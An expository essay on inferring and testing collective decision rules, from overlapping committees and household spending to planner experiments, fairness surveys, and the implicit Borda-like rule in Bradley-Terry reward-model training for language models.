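In *Vote revelation*, Gomberg (2011) imagines someone trying to understand the Soviet Politburo. She can read its decisions in *Pravda* and identify its members from the line-up on Lenin's mausoleum, but she knows neither their preferences nor their voting rule. One decision would teach her little, but she could learn much more if different committees drawn from the same people decided the same question, provided each person votes the same way whoever else is on the committee.

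In later work Gomberg applied this idea to *unanimity with a default*. There are two alternatives, and the default wins unless every member of the committee prefers the other one, as when a jury acquits unless all its members vote to convict. The outsider does not need to know which alternative is the default. Two conditions must hold:

- *Expansion*: if two committees choose the same alternative, a committee made up of all their members chooses it too.
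- *No more than one reversal*: if adding members to a committee changes its decision, adding still more members does not change it back.

Expansion holds because no member wants to keep the default when two committees both overturn it, and each committee has a member who wants to keep it when both retain it. The reversal condition holds because new members can change a decision only by vetoing a move away from the default, and members who join later cannot remove that veto. Gomberg proves that any record meeting both conditions is rationalizable if it includes every committee formed by merging others in the record. If some merged committees are missing, the outsider first has to work out what they would have chosen.

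His example has four people and five recorded decisions:

| Committee | Choice |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | b |
| 2 and 3 | b |
| 3 and 4 | b |
| 1 and 3 | a |
| 1 and 4 | a |

By expansion, persons 1, 3 and 4 would together choose a, and all four would choose b. But persons 3 and 4 choose b by themselves. Adding person 1 changes the decision to a, and adding person 2 changes it back to b, which makes two reversals when at most one is allowed. Checking each default directly also shows a contradiction. If b is the default, persons 1, 3 and 4 must all prefer a, so 3 and 4 should have chosen a. If a is the default, all four must prefer b, so no committee should have chosen a.

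The same five decisions also refute majority rule with equal votes, if committees record ties as ties. Person 1 must favour a, because otherwise persons 3 and 4 would both have to favour a and could not have chosen b together. Person 2 must then outvote person 1, which is impossible with equal votes. Weighted majority rule fits the decisions if, for example, person 1 casts two votes for a and persons 2, 3 and 4 cast three, one and one for b.

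Weighted majority also cannot explain a record in which every pair of three people chooses b, but all three together choose a, whatever the weights. Adding up the weighted votes in the three pairs counts each person exactly twice, and b is ahead in the total. It must therefore also be ahead when all three vote together and each person counts once.

Gomberg's condition for weighted majority generalises this argument. It compares two equally long lists of committees in which each person appears as often on one list as on the other. The lists may repeat committees and include empty ones, which count as ties. The condition is violated if, ignoring positions where both committees tie, every committee on one list leans further towards a than the committee opposite it on the other. Gomberg proves that a record fits weighted majority if and only if it satisfies this condition.

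With three or more alternatives, the outsider can test whether a group chooses by awarding points and adding them up, even if she does not know how many points each place in a ranking is worth. Suppose three separate committees, with no members in common, choose a, b and c. When the members of a fourth committee join each of them in turn, the choices change to b, c and a. The fourth committee's members must then have given b more points than a, c more than b, and a more than c, which is impossible. The committees therefore cannot all be using plurality, the Borda count or any other single rule that adds up points. The outsider can conclude this without seeing the fourth committee decide alone.

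A record that does not fit the proposed rule might instead refute the assumption that people vote the same way in every committee, since members may vote strategically or defer to a colleague. If the group's rule is public, such a record is evidence that some members changed their votes depending on who else was on the committee. Gomberg suggests looking at Colombia's Constitutional Court, where overlapping three-member panels drawn from nine judges rule on similar cases, though he left collecting and analysing those rulings for later.

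### Changing what the group can choose

Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, keeps the same people and varies the actions open to them. A record lists the joint actions they select from each combination of feasible actions. The record is *Pareto-rationalizable* if there are preferences for which the selected joint actions are exactly the Pareto optima, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It is *Nash-rationalizable* if there are preferences for which the selected joint actions are exactly the Nash equilibria, where nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

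Suppose Ann and Ben can each go to the park or the cinema, and both go to the park. Later Ben can go only to the park, and Ann goes to the cinema. If both going to the park was the only Pareto optimum among the original four possibilities, each of the other three was worse for Ann or Ben and better for neither. One of those three was Ann going to the cinema while Ben went to the park, so Ann should still have gone to the park the second time. Therefore, no preferences make this record Pareto-rationalizable.

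Sprumont shows that if two people always select a single joint action, every Nash-rationalizable record is also Pareto-rationalizable, though the reverse is false. This holds even for choices made in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An observer who does not know their preferences can suppose that two prisoners who always confess both like confessing. A record of single joint actions could therefore show that two people were not playing a Nash equilibrium, but never that they were playing one and failing to cooperate.

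The test of efficiency works only if the selected actions must be exactly the Pareto optima. If they only have to be among the Pareto optima, every record passes, as *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* also shows. *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2002) explains that the observer can suppose two people have opposite rankings. Any change that helps one then hurts the other, so every action is efficient.

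Adding a status quo and requiring that nobody end up worse off than under it restores some testable content. Suppose a, b and c are always available and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If the group chooses a when the status quo is b, everyone must prefer a to b. If the group also chooses b when the status quo is c, that second choice is inefficient, because everyone would rather have a.

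In general, if a chain of such choices implies that everyone prefers x to y, the group must never choose y when x is available. For five people, every record that meets this condition is rationalizable if there are fewer than 12 alternatives, but some are not if there are 12 or more.

### What couples buy

Prices and incomes change what a household can afford, so spending records are a natural place to apply these ideas. Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 and a bottle of wine costs 2. A couple buys 6 loaves and 2 bottles for 10, although 2 loaves and 3 bottles would have cost 8. Later the price of wine rises to 5, and the couple buys 2 loaves and 3 bottles for 17, although the earlier basket would have cost 16. A single person with stable tastes who always wants more would not do this, because the first purchase implies a preference for the first basket and the second implies the opposite. A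 couple might do it if one partner chose the first basket and the other chose the second.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, looked for such contradictions in a Russian survey. Their sample contained 108 single people and 148 couples, all employed and with nobody else in the household. They had eight observations of each household between 1994 and 2003, covering 21 kinds of goods and services. They tested each household separately, so they did not have to assume that different people have similar tastes.

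All 108 single people passed the test for a single decision maker, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) failed it. All 148 couples passed a test of the *collective model*, in which each partner has stable preferences and the couple's spending is Pareto-efficient. This model allows the partners' bargaining power to change between observations. If their power stays fixed, the model has the same implications as a single decision maker. The 31 failures are therefore evidence that couples don't always combine their preferences with the same weights. Because the collective model allows those weights to change, passing its test is not evidence that a couple followed one fixed rule.

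A couple's purchases can fail the collective test, but only if there are at least three goods and three observations. Suppose that in each of three periods a different good costs 10 and the other two cost 1. Each time, the couple buys 10 units of the expensive good and 1 of each of the others, for a total of 102. In any period, the baskets from the other two periods would together have cost 42. If each partner liked one of those baskets at least as much as the one the couple bought, the couple could have bought both, had money left over, and made both partners better off. Each of the three baskets must therefore be the favourite of at least one partner. This is impossible with only two partners, so the purchases refute the model.

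Few real households behave this oddly, and Cherchye and colleagues checked how often their tests would catch couples who spent their budgets at random:

| Version of the model | Real couples that failed | Random couples caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision maker | 31 of 148 | 12.6% |
| One partner gets 40% of the budget, the other 60%; they may swap | 0 of 148 | 2.15% |
| One partner controls the whole budget; they may swap | 0 of 148 | 0.05% |

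Real couples failed the test for a single decision maker more often than random ones did, which is strong evidence against that model. Passing the test for the general collective model is much less informative. That model permits everything that the last version in the table permits, so at most one random couple in 2,000 would fail its test. In more than nine simulations out of ten, none of the 148 random couples failed even the last version.

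Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on the finding that at least one random couple failed the 40–60 version in 96% of simulations, while no real couple failed it. This is good evidence that the real couples were not all spending at random, but it provides little information about any particular couple. When they allowed the budget shares to change only where the test for a single decision maker had found a contradiction, 11.6% of random couples and nine real couples failed the 40–60 version.

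Some questions about a couple cannot be answered from any finite number of observations of their spending. *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2008) shows this for a version of the model that does not require people to like mixtures of goods. If spending fits the model at all, it fits whether one assumes that the partners share everything or that each consumes separately. Spending data also cannot show whether one partner's consumption pleases or annoys the other.

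### What changes in each record

| Record | What changes | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts, unknown number of voters | the pair on offer | nothing about majority rule |
| Pairwise verdicts, known number of voters | the pair on offer | a neutral and independent rule, if the record is long enough |
| Overlapping committees | who decides | unanimity with a default, weighted majority, awarding points |
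| Joint actions | the feasible actions | selecting exactly the Pareto optima |
| Choices with a status quo | the status quo and the options | efficient choices that leave nobody worse off |
| Household spending | prices and budgets | a single decision maker, efficient spending |

None of these records contains a change in anyone's preferences. Overlapping committees come closest, because they change whose preferences count, but each person must keep the same ranking throughout. Even if the five people who hold P chose from every possible list of options in every possible committee, the outsider would not observe what they would choose at Q, so she still could not refute independence on its own.

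## Experiments and surveys that vary the profile

An experimenter can create a missing profile such as Q by paying people according to what the group chooses. If she promises persons 4 and 5 the most money for b, less for c and nothing for a, they have a reason to rank the alternatives as they do at P. If she swaps the payments for a and c, they have a reason to rank them as they do at Q. The group's choice then tests theories of how groups behave. She can also show people invented profiles and ask what the group ought to choose, which tests whether they accept a rule or an axiom.

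### Committees with paid preferences

Charles Plott, a pioneer of laboratory experiments in economics, held that preferences, institutions and physical possibilities together determine outcomes. Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, explain why this view led him to the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the preferences and the procedure instead of guessing at them. The experimenter has to assume that the source of the preferences and the nature of the alternatives don't matter, so that payments can substitute for a politician's convictions.

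In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had committees of five choose a point in a plane by majority vote, with no fixed agenda. Each member's payment depended on the point chosen, and members could not reveal the amounts. For some sets of payments there was a *core*, here a point that no majority would give up for another. It corresponds to a Condorcet winner when there are very many alternatives.

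Fiorina and Plott compared the decisions with the predictions of more than a dozen models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The core consistently predicted best, although they had expected the formal models to fail. When they used payments for which no core existed, the decisions were less scattered than some theories implied.

Fiorina and Plott's first series of experiments produced 40 decisions. In 17 of them, at least one proposal defeated five or more others but did not become the committee's final choice. An earlier experiment by other researchers had stopped as soon as a proposal won five times. If Fiorina and Plott had used the same stopping rule and members had behaved the same way, those 17 decisions would have been different. Such an experiment therefore tests majority voting together with a procedure for making proposals and a rule for when to stop,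 and the outcome can depend on all three.

The results also differed considerably between high and low stakes. If a committee with small payments chooses an outcome outside the core, the theory may be wrong, or the members may want something other than the money. Some members pleaded for a better deal, and others often wrongly assumed that everyone's payments were the same. Paying people makes their preferences much easier to know, but the experimenter can still be wrong about them.

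Later experiments have varied the procedure more than the profile. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, took two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott and had committees decide repeatedly while their preferences stayed fixed. The decisions moved away from the core as the experiment went on. Since the payments stayed the same, no single aggregation rule applied to them describes the committees' decisions. Fiorina and Plott had warned that members might behave differently if they saw a decision as one stage of a longer game.

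The profiles in these studies are also special. Plott and Rogerson, in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule: Dynamic Theories and Experimental Results*, call the core a very good predictor where it exists, but add that it usually does not exist. Comparing a profile that has a core with one that lacks it is a good test of theories about the core, but it covers very few of the possible profiles.

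An experimenter could test independence the same way, by giving some committees P and others Q under the same procedure. If nearly all the P committees chose b and nearly all the Q committees chose a, their practice would violate independence, even if their written rule was majority voting. She would have to assume the two sets of committees were otherwise alike, which is easier to defend if she assigns people at random. The result would still not show that the committees had done anything wrong.

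### What people choose for others at profile P

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, asked 405 Swiss students to act as planners for groups of five online workers. Each alternative was a different way of assigning five tasks, such as labelling images or filtering hate speech, to the five workers, who would each be paid $15 for one task. Planners saw how every worker ranked the alternatives, but the alternatives appeared only as geometric symbols, so planners could not overrule a worker because they found that worker's taste in tasks odd. One planner in four had a real group, whose profile appeared unmarked among the invented ones, so any choice might affect real workers but would never affect the planner.

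Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 of the 42 patterns of opinion that an anonymous and neutral rule could treat differently, choosing those on which well-known rules disagree most usefully. One of the 17 is P with the letters changed. For this pattern, 86% of planners chose b and 13% chose a, the favourite of three of the five workers.

That choice alone shows only that most planners did not follow the majority at P, where b wins once a second place is worth just over a third of a first. Other profiles have higher thresholds. In the most extreme, four workers rank z over y over x and the fifth ranks x over y over z. Nobody ranks y first, and it wins only if a second place is worth more than four fifths of a first. Still, 29% of planners chose y, which spares the fifth worker her last choice but gives the other four their second choice instead of their first.

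Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each planner to whichever of 44 rules best explained her 17 choices. Twenty-two of the rules were ordinary, and the other 22 were the same rules applied to everyone's rankings reversed, to detect planners who were careless or spiteful.

| Rule that fits best | Share of planners |
|---|---|
| Points, with second place worth more than half of first | 62.5% |
| Pairwise majority | under 5% |
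| Points, with elimination of the lowest scorer | 4.7% |
| Plurality | 1% |

The two most common individual types were the Borda count and rules close to choosing the alternative with the fewest last places, which together covered 30 to 40% of planners. The assigned rules fit well, with 42% of planners matching theirs at every profile. The average planner departed from her rule about as often as someone who picked at random at 1.7 of the 17 profiles and followed the rule at the rest.

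With so many rules to choose from, many planners would fit some rule by luck. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore left out one profile at a time, assigned each planner a rule based on the other 16, and predicted the missing choice. The predictions scored 0.85 on a scale where random choices would score 0.33 and perfect predictions 1. Shuffling the assigned rules among planners lowered the score to 0.76. The predictions are evidence about an unobserved row of a planner's table, and using her own choices on the other profiles made them more accurate.

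The result also held outside the student sample. Ambuehl and Bernheim recruited 805 people in the United States and 712 in Sweden for a version with donations to charities. Only 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner at both of the profiles designed to distinguish pairwise majority from point systems. Students who directed donations to Swiss political parties instead of assigning work were somewhat less inclined to favour compromises, but most still used point systems.

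### A test of independence

The planners' choices are also relevant to independence. In one profile, one worker ranks a over b over c, two rank c over b over a, and two rank b over a over c. Three of the five prefer b to c, and 99% of planners chose b. At P, three of the five prefer a to b, but 86% of planners chose b. At least 84% of planners must therefore have chosen b both times, siding with the majority of workers in the first profile and the minority at P.

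A planner who treated all workers alike and all alternatives alike, and who obeyed independence, would have to treat both splits the same way. She could make both choices only if she regarded every three-to-two split as a tie and happened to break the ties in this pattern, but such tie-breaking can hardly explain results this lopsided. The symbols and colours changed from one profile to the next, so planners had no fixed names to favour.

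Ambuehl and Bernheim tested a related idea by removing an alternative. One worker ranks x over y over z, another ranks x over z over y, and the other three rank y over x over z. Almost nobody chooses z, but what planners know about it affects their choice between x and y:

| What planners saw | Chose x | Chose y |
|---|---|---|
| All three alternatives available | 63% | 37% |
| z unavailable, but still shown in the rankings | 57% | 43% |
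| z removed from the rankings too | 1% | 99% |

The small change between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the change in the last row could not. Planners ruled out z as an option but still used it as information, much as Pearce would treat the dead candidate.

Part of the reason is that planners treated ranks as signs of how strongly workers felt. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked them to guess how much money workers would want for doing their first-, second- and third-choice tasks, and asked similar questions about political donations. Planners whose guesses put the second choice closer to the first tended to give second places more weight. But a planner's weights in one setting predicted her weights in the other even though her guesses about work did not predict her guesses about politics, so people seem to care about ranks partly for their own sake.

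### Different answers to one profile

The studies described so far vary the profile and check whether the answer changes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, in effect kept the profile fixed and varied the facts behind it. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Jones benefits only from grapefruit, while Smith benefits equally from both fruits. In every version below, Jones therefore ranks divisions by how many grapefruit he gets, and Smith by how many pieces of fruit he gets.

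In the first version, Jones absorbs 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit, and Smith absorbs 50 from each piece of either fruit. Other versions lower Smith's figure, or replace the amount absorbed with the price in cents that each man would pay per pound or the amount of the vitamin he believes the fruit contains. In each of the most common answers, Smith gets all the avocados and any grapefruit that Jones doesn't get.

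| What the figures describe | Smith's figure (Jones: 100) | Respondents | Grapefruit for Jones in the most common answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins absorbed | 50 | 163 | 8 | 82% |
| Vitamins absorbed | 20 | 146 | 4 | 82% |
| Vitamins absorbed | 9.1 | 52 | 2 | 38% |
| Price he would pay | 50 | 122 | 12 | 35% |
| Price he would pay | 20 | 102 | 12 | 47% |
| Vitamins he believes in | 50 | 145 | 8 | 51% |

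When the figures described needs, most people equalised the vitamins the two men would absorb, except when Smith's body was so inefficient that this would leave Jones very little. When the figures described tastes, the most common answer gave Jones every grapefruit, and lowering Smith's figure made that answer more common. Each respondent saw only one version, so the table compares different groups of people, but the differences are much too large to be due to chance in who was assigned to each group.

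No rule that uses only rankings can give these different answers, because the rankings are the same throughout. Adding information about how much each man benefits is not enough either, since Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe the needs and tastes versions with identical numbers. This supports Samuelson's complaint that neutrality excludes facts that matter to a fair division. It also limits Ambuehl and Bernheim's result. Their planners saw only rankings of symbols, so the study shows which rule people use when they know nothing else. A planner who learned that one worker ranked a task last because of an injury might well choose differently at the same profile.

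The version about beliefs even produced answers that violate the Pareto condition. A third of respondents gave each man six of each fruit, although both men would think themselves better off if Jones had nine grapefruit and Smith had everything else. One can defend this answer on the grounds that the true vitamin content is the same for both men, so their disagreement is no reason to treat them differently. But this defense requires accepting that unanimous preferences don't count for much when they rest on contradictory beliefs about the facts.

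Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert's book *Empirical Social Choice* (2012) collects much of the questionnaire research that followed. Some of these studies concern how to divide what people have produced, rather than a gift. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, found that respondents regarded differences in effort as the main justification for differences in income. The respondents disagreed strongly about whether innate ability should be rewarded, and a ranking of incomes contains no information about either effort or ability.

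### Asking about rules and axioms directly

Researchers can also ask people directly which voting rule or axiom they prefer, but the answers may reflect concerns other than how to combine honest rankings. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote in which 22 experts on voting theory considered 18 rules. Approval voting won, followed by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places. The experts were considering everything that matters in an election, including how easily voters could manipulate it, whereas the planners knew that the rankings were honest.

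Several experiments have let participants choose between voting procedures, usually from a short list. Hoffer and Niederjohn had groups determine their own voting rule, and they note that the only earlier experiment to do so offered just simple majority and unanimity. A participant in such a study has to predict what each rule would do for profiles she has not seen. She may find a rule appealing but dislike its results. She may also prefer a procedure because it helps her win or because it seems a respectful way to decide.

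The same difficulty is worse for questions about axioms. Axioms are hard to explain to people who have never studied them, and someone may accept several that no rule can satisfy together. Even Samuelson long endorsed independence, which his own approach violated. This is a reason to ask about particular profiles as well, and to check whether the answers agree with what people say about the general condition.

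Planners' choices and their stated views may not agree very closely. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked their American and Swedish planners whether a polarising candidate or a compromise candidate better represented the will of the citizens, and about 80% said the compromise did. Planners who gave second places more weight were only slightly more likely to say this.

### Does acceptance justify a rule?

One objection is that a survey can only show what people think is fair. If 86% of planners choose b at P, the other 13% may still be right. The three workers who prefer a could argue that the planners gave too much weight to the distances between ranks, and surveying more planners would not refute them.

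Yaari and Bar-Hillel reply that a theory of justice has to be tested against some kind of evidence, and that the relevant evidence is people's moral judgements. They borrow John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which one revises principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until neither needs further change. On this view, a survey can count against an axiom without refuting it, because a good enough theory may eventually give us reason to reject some of the judgements. They thought the study of justice was still far from having such a theory.

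Ambuehl and Bernheim mention a more political reply, that policy makers in a representative democracy arguably ought to defer to citizens about how to combine preferences. On this view, citizens' acceptance of a rule matters even if they have no special insight into fairness, because the rule will govern them and they are owed a justification they can accept. This reply is stronger, but it makes the choice of respondents important, and the views of Swiss students are a poor substitute for those of the five people at P.

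It also doesn't show what to do when the people affected disagree. No single rule fitted most of the planners, so a group that wanted to adopt the most acceptable rule would first have to decide how to combine its members' opinions about rules. If it used majority vote, it would be relying on a method that few planners used when choosing for others. The most acceptable outcomes may also come from rules that are easy to manipulate. The 2024 revision of Ambuehl and Bernheim's *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* concludes that principles that make manipulation difficult tend to produce outcomes people find unappealing.

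People may also react differently to a real profile than to an invented one. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) acknowledge that critics often fault questionnaires for giving respondents too little incentive to answer carefully. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that their respondents would divide real fruit in the same way, but they argued that the hypothetical answer is more relevant to a theory of justice. That is plausible if real behaviour differs because people become selfish, but less so if the real case makes them notice something they had overlooked.

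Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners knew that any choice might affect real workers, which is an improvement, but the result did not affect the planners themselves, and they did not have to explain it to anyone. The people who lose at P might find b harder to accept than the planners did. An experimenter could test this by paying each respondent according to one of the five rankings, much as the cereal experiment on explanations did, but would then have trouble telling whether a respondent who objected to b thought it unfair or just wanted the money.

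## The rule that reward training applies to its raters

In many of the cases so far, the outsider knew everyone's ranking and had to guess the rule. A developer who trains a reward model has the opposite problem. The rule is computer code that she can read and run, but she sees only scattered pieces of the raters' preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the one she prefers. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, gives each response a score s. The Bradley-Terry model turns these scores into a prediction:

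chance that a rater prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if its score is higher by 2. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if that chance was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons, without using information about who made them. A later stage trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores.

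*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this loss as part of the standard recipe, with labels from human raters, a prompted language model or both. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model, uses a Bradley-Terry reward model in one stage and has separate stages for reasoning and coding. Its developers used an open reward model instead of collecting new labels, so they relied on the judgements of somebody else's raters. Other developers now have a model write criteria for each prompt and judge responses against them. *CDRRM* (2026) takes this approach but still learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Bradley-Terry fitting therefore remains common, though it is now one of several sources of reward.

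### Why the fitted order matches the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count if every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons and the model can give each response any score.

Raising one response's score slightly changes the total loss at a rate equal to the wins the model predicts for that response minus its actual wins. At the lowest possible loss this rate is zero for every response, so predicted wins equal actual wins. If b has a higher score than a, the model predicts more wins for b, because b is favored over a and has better odds than a against any other response. So b must actually have won more often. When every rater judges every pair, a response's wins are its Borda points.

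The table shows the result for three responses and five raters who hold P, and then for the same raters if they held Q. Each response takes part in ten comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores are set to average zero.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at P | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Fitted score at P | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.93 |
| Wins at Q | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Fitted score at Q, with a small penalty | 1.42 | 1.05 | −2.46 |

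At P, the fitted model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer b to a, but only 40% do. No set of scores can match the raters' split on all three pairs, and beating c five times raises b's score.

At Q, c never wins, so lowering its score always reduces the loss and no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution and keeps the Borda order. The scores for Q use a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores. a and b change places between P and Q, as they do under the Borda count.

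The match with Borda depends on comparing all pairs equally often. Suppose the developer who faces P collects more comparisons of a with b, and raters still split three to two on them. If that pair gets twice as many comparisons as each of the others, a and b tie, and if it gets more than that, a comes first. The raters' opinions haven't changed, so the developer's choice of how often to show them each pair can decide the winner.

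*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses profile P, with colours in place of letters, to argue that reward training can give a counterintuitive result, since the favourite of three people out of five loses. Most of Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners also chose the Borda winner for this pattern, which weakens the example. But the planners knew they were choosing a compromise, whereas a developer may believe she is only measuring what raters like.

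She may also get much less of a compromise than the scores suggest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the later training stage can magnify small gaps between scores. In the usual setup, this stage multiplies the odds of one response against another by the exponential of the gap times a number the developer chooses. If that number is 10, the gap of 0.31 between b and a multiplies the odds of b against a by about 21.

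### When responses share features

A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it cannot set each response's score independently and instead computes it from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each rater ranks responses by their own weighted sum of those features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model.

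They proved that fitting such scores with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate the Pareto condition, which the Borda count always satisfies. It can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*. If the majority verdicts form a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, this condition requires the scores to produce that ranking. The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, so switching to another common loss does not rule out these violations.

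The proof starts with three responses that two groups of raters rank in opposite orders. It then adds a copy of each response, so close to the original that the best weights hardly change. But one copy differs from its original in a way that both groups like and the best weights penalise, so it scores lower than the original even though every rater prefers it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using an example with only one rater. Suppose the two features are length and accuracy, and the squares of their weights must add up to 1. The rater cares ten times as much about accuracy as about length.

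| Response | Length | Accuracy | Rater's own value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | −0.05 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the best fit puts almost all the weight on length and ranks b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is much longer than the others, so a large weight on length reduces the loss a lot in both. Since b and c are nearly identical, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights in a similar way without an imposed limit, because large weights increase the loss wherever raters disagree.

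Ge and colleagues also looked for a rule that avoids both failures. A rule that uses only which response wins each majority contest restores majority consistency, but they show that no such rule can satisfy the Pareto condition here. Their own rule ranks responses by the number of contests they win, as far as some choice of weights allows, without reversing any unanimous preference. It satisfies both conditions, but the developer has to know which preferences are unanimous.

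### Richer models, better data and other losses

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto condition can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So for any fixed degree some data will cause a failure, but a sufficiently flexible model might still handle a particular data set.

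They also tried changing the comparisons instead of the model. For weighted sums of features, under suitable assumptions, the Pareto condition holds again if the two responses in a pair always differ by the same amount and the differences point equally often in every direction. In the length example, this would stop the comparisons with a from dominating. Real responses will not meet these conditions exactly, and majority consistency can fail even when they hold. Still, the result is a reason for developers to look at which pairs they collect.

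Making a reward model more flexible cannot remove disagreement among its raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from preferences that no single set of scores can match. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. A model that cannot tell x from z has to predict an even split between them. A model that can tell them apart would need to score each response 0.69 higher than the next to match these preferences, but the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

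Their theory implies that finer features shrink the first part and can enlarge the second. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But with unlimited data and a perfect fit, finer features should not increase the best total loss, because a model that can distinguish two responses can also give them the same score.

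*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changes the loss in order to change the voting rule. Its losses are meant to imitate the Copeland rule, which counts contests won, and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. At P, ranking a over b over c contradicts 4 of the 15 judgements and ranking b over a over c contradicts 5, so the Kemeny rule puts a first. The new losses level off once one response scores far enough above the other, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as the model scores the rejected response further above the preferred one.

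The proof for the Copeland loss considers one pair of responses at a time, and for a single pair the Bradley-Terry loss also ranks the majority's choice higher. The proof therefore does not show that the fitted order of three or more responses follows the Copeland rule. But this line of work does make the choice of rule explicit, so a developer who wants a different rule can try to write it into the loss.

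### A known rule and a mostly unseen profile

The developer does not have to guess what the rule is, because she has the code. She can run her loss function on judgements that nobody gave, and the row for Q in the table of fitted scores comes from doing this. Reading the code may not tell her which axioms the rule satisfies, since the Pareto failure took a proof to find.

She knows much less about the profile. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that voters in an election usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible prompts and responses are endless. Each rater judges only a few of them, and few raters judge any given response. The reward model must also score responses that no rater has judged.

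Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, pooling the labels discards information. Suppose that in one pool, one rater ranks b over a over c and another ranks c over a over b. In a second pool, one ranks a over b over c and the other ranks c over b over a. Both pools split evenly on every pair, but a is nobody's favourite in the first and one rater's favourite in the second. Plurality rule counts favourites, so no method can carry it out using only pooled comparisons, which are identical for the two pools. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by place, only the Borda count and rules equivalent to it can work from such data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying how preferences vary among raters requires rankings of at least three responses.

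Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want an AI system to give each response with a probability that reflects the share of raters who rank it first. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, a system trained only to maximise the score will always give that one. Pooled comparisons do not reveal the first-choice shares, so they work out which shares are possible and choose probabilities based on that range. In the example with two pools, a's share could be anything from zero to a half.

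At P, the same method would recover the shares exactly if each rater had a consistent ranking. Everyone prefers b to c, which leaves only three possible rankings, and a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%. These numbers are possible only if 60% of raters rank a over b over c and 40% rank b over c over a. But the method works only because the developer has assumed that the split between a and b reflects a lasting disagreement.

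### What a 60–40 split can mean

Pooled labels alone cannot justify that assumption. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses reveal the overall split but not whether it comes from lasting disagreement, from wavering, or from raters who have no preference and must pick something. The table shows four groups of raters, each of which would choose a over b 60% of the time.

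| Raters | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself when asked again | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose a, 40% always choose b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| All choose a 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Half choose a 80% of the time, half 40% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% always choose a, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Collecting more anonymous labels would not separate these groups. Asking the same raters again distinguishes the first two groups from each other and from the rest. Saravanan and colleagues show that, when choosing a is scored +1 and choosing b is scored −1, the gap between the two kinds of disagreement in the table is exactly half the variance of the raters' lasting tendencies. Separating the last two groups also requires letting raters abstain.

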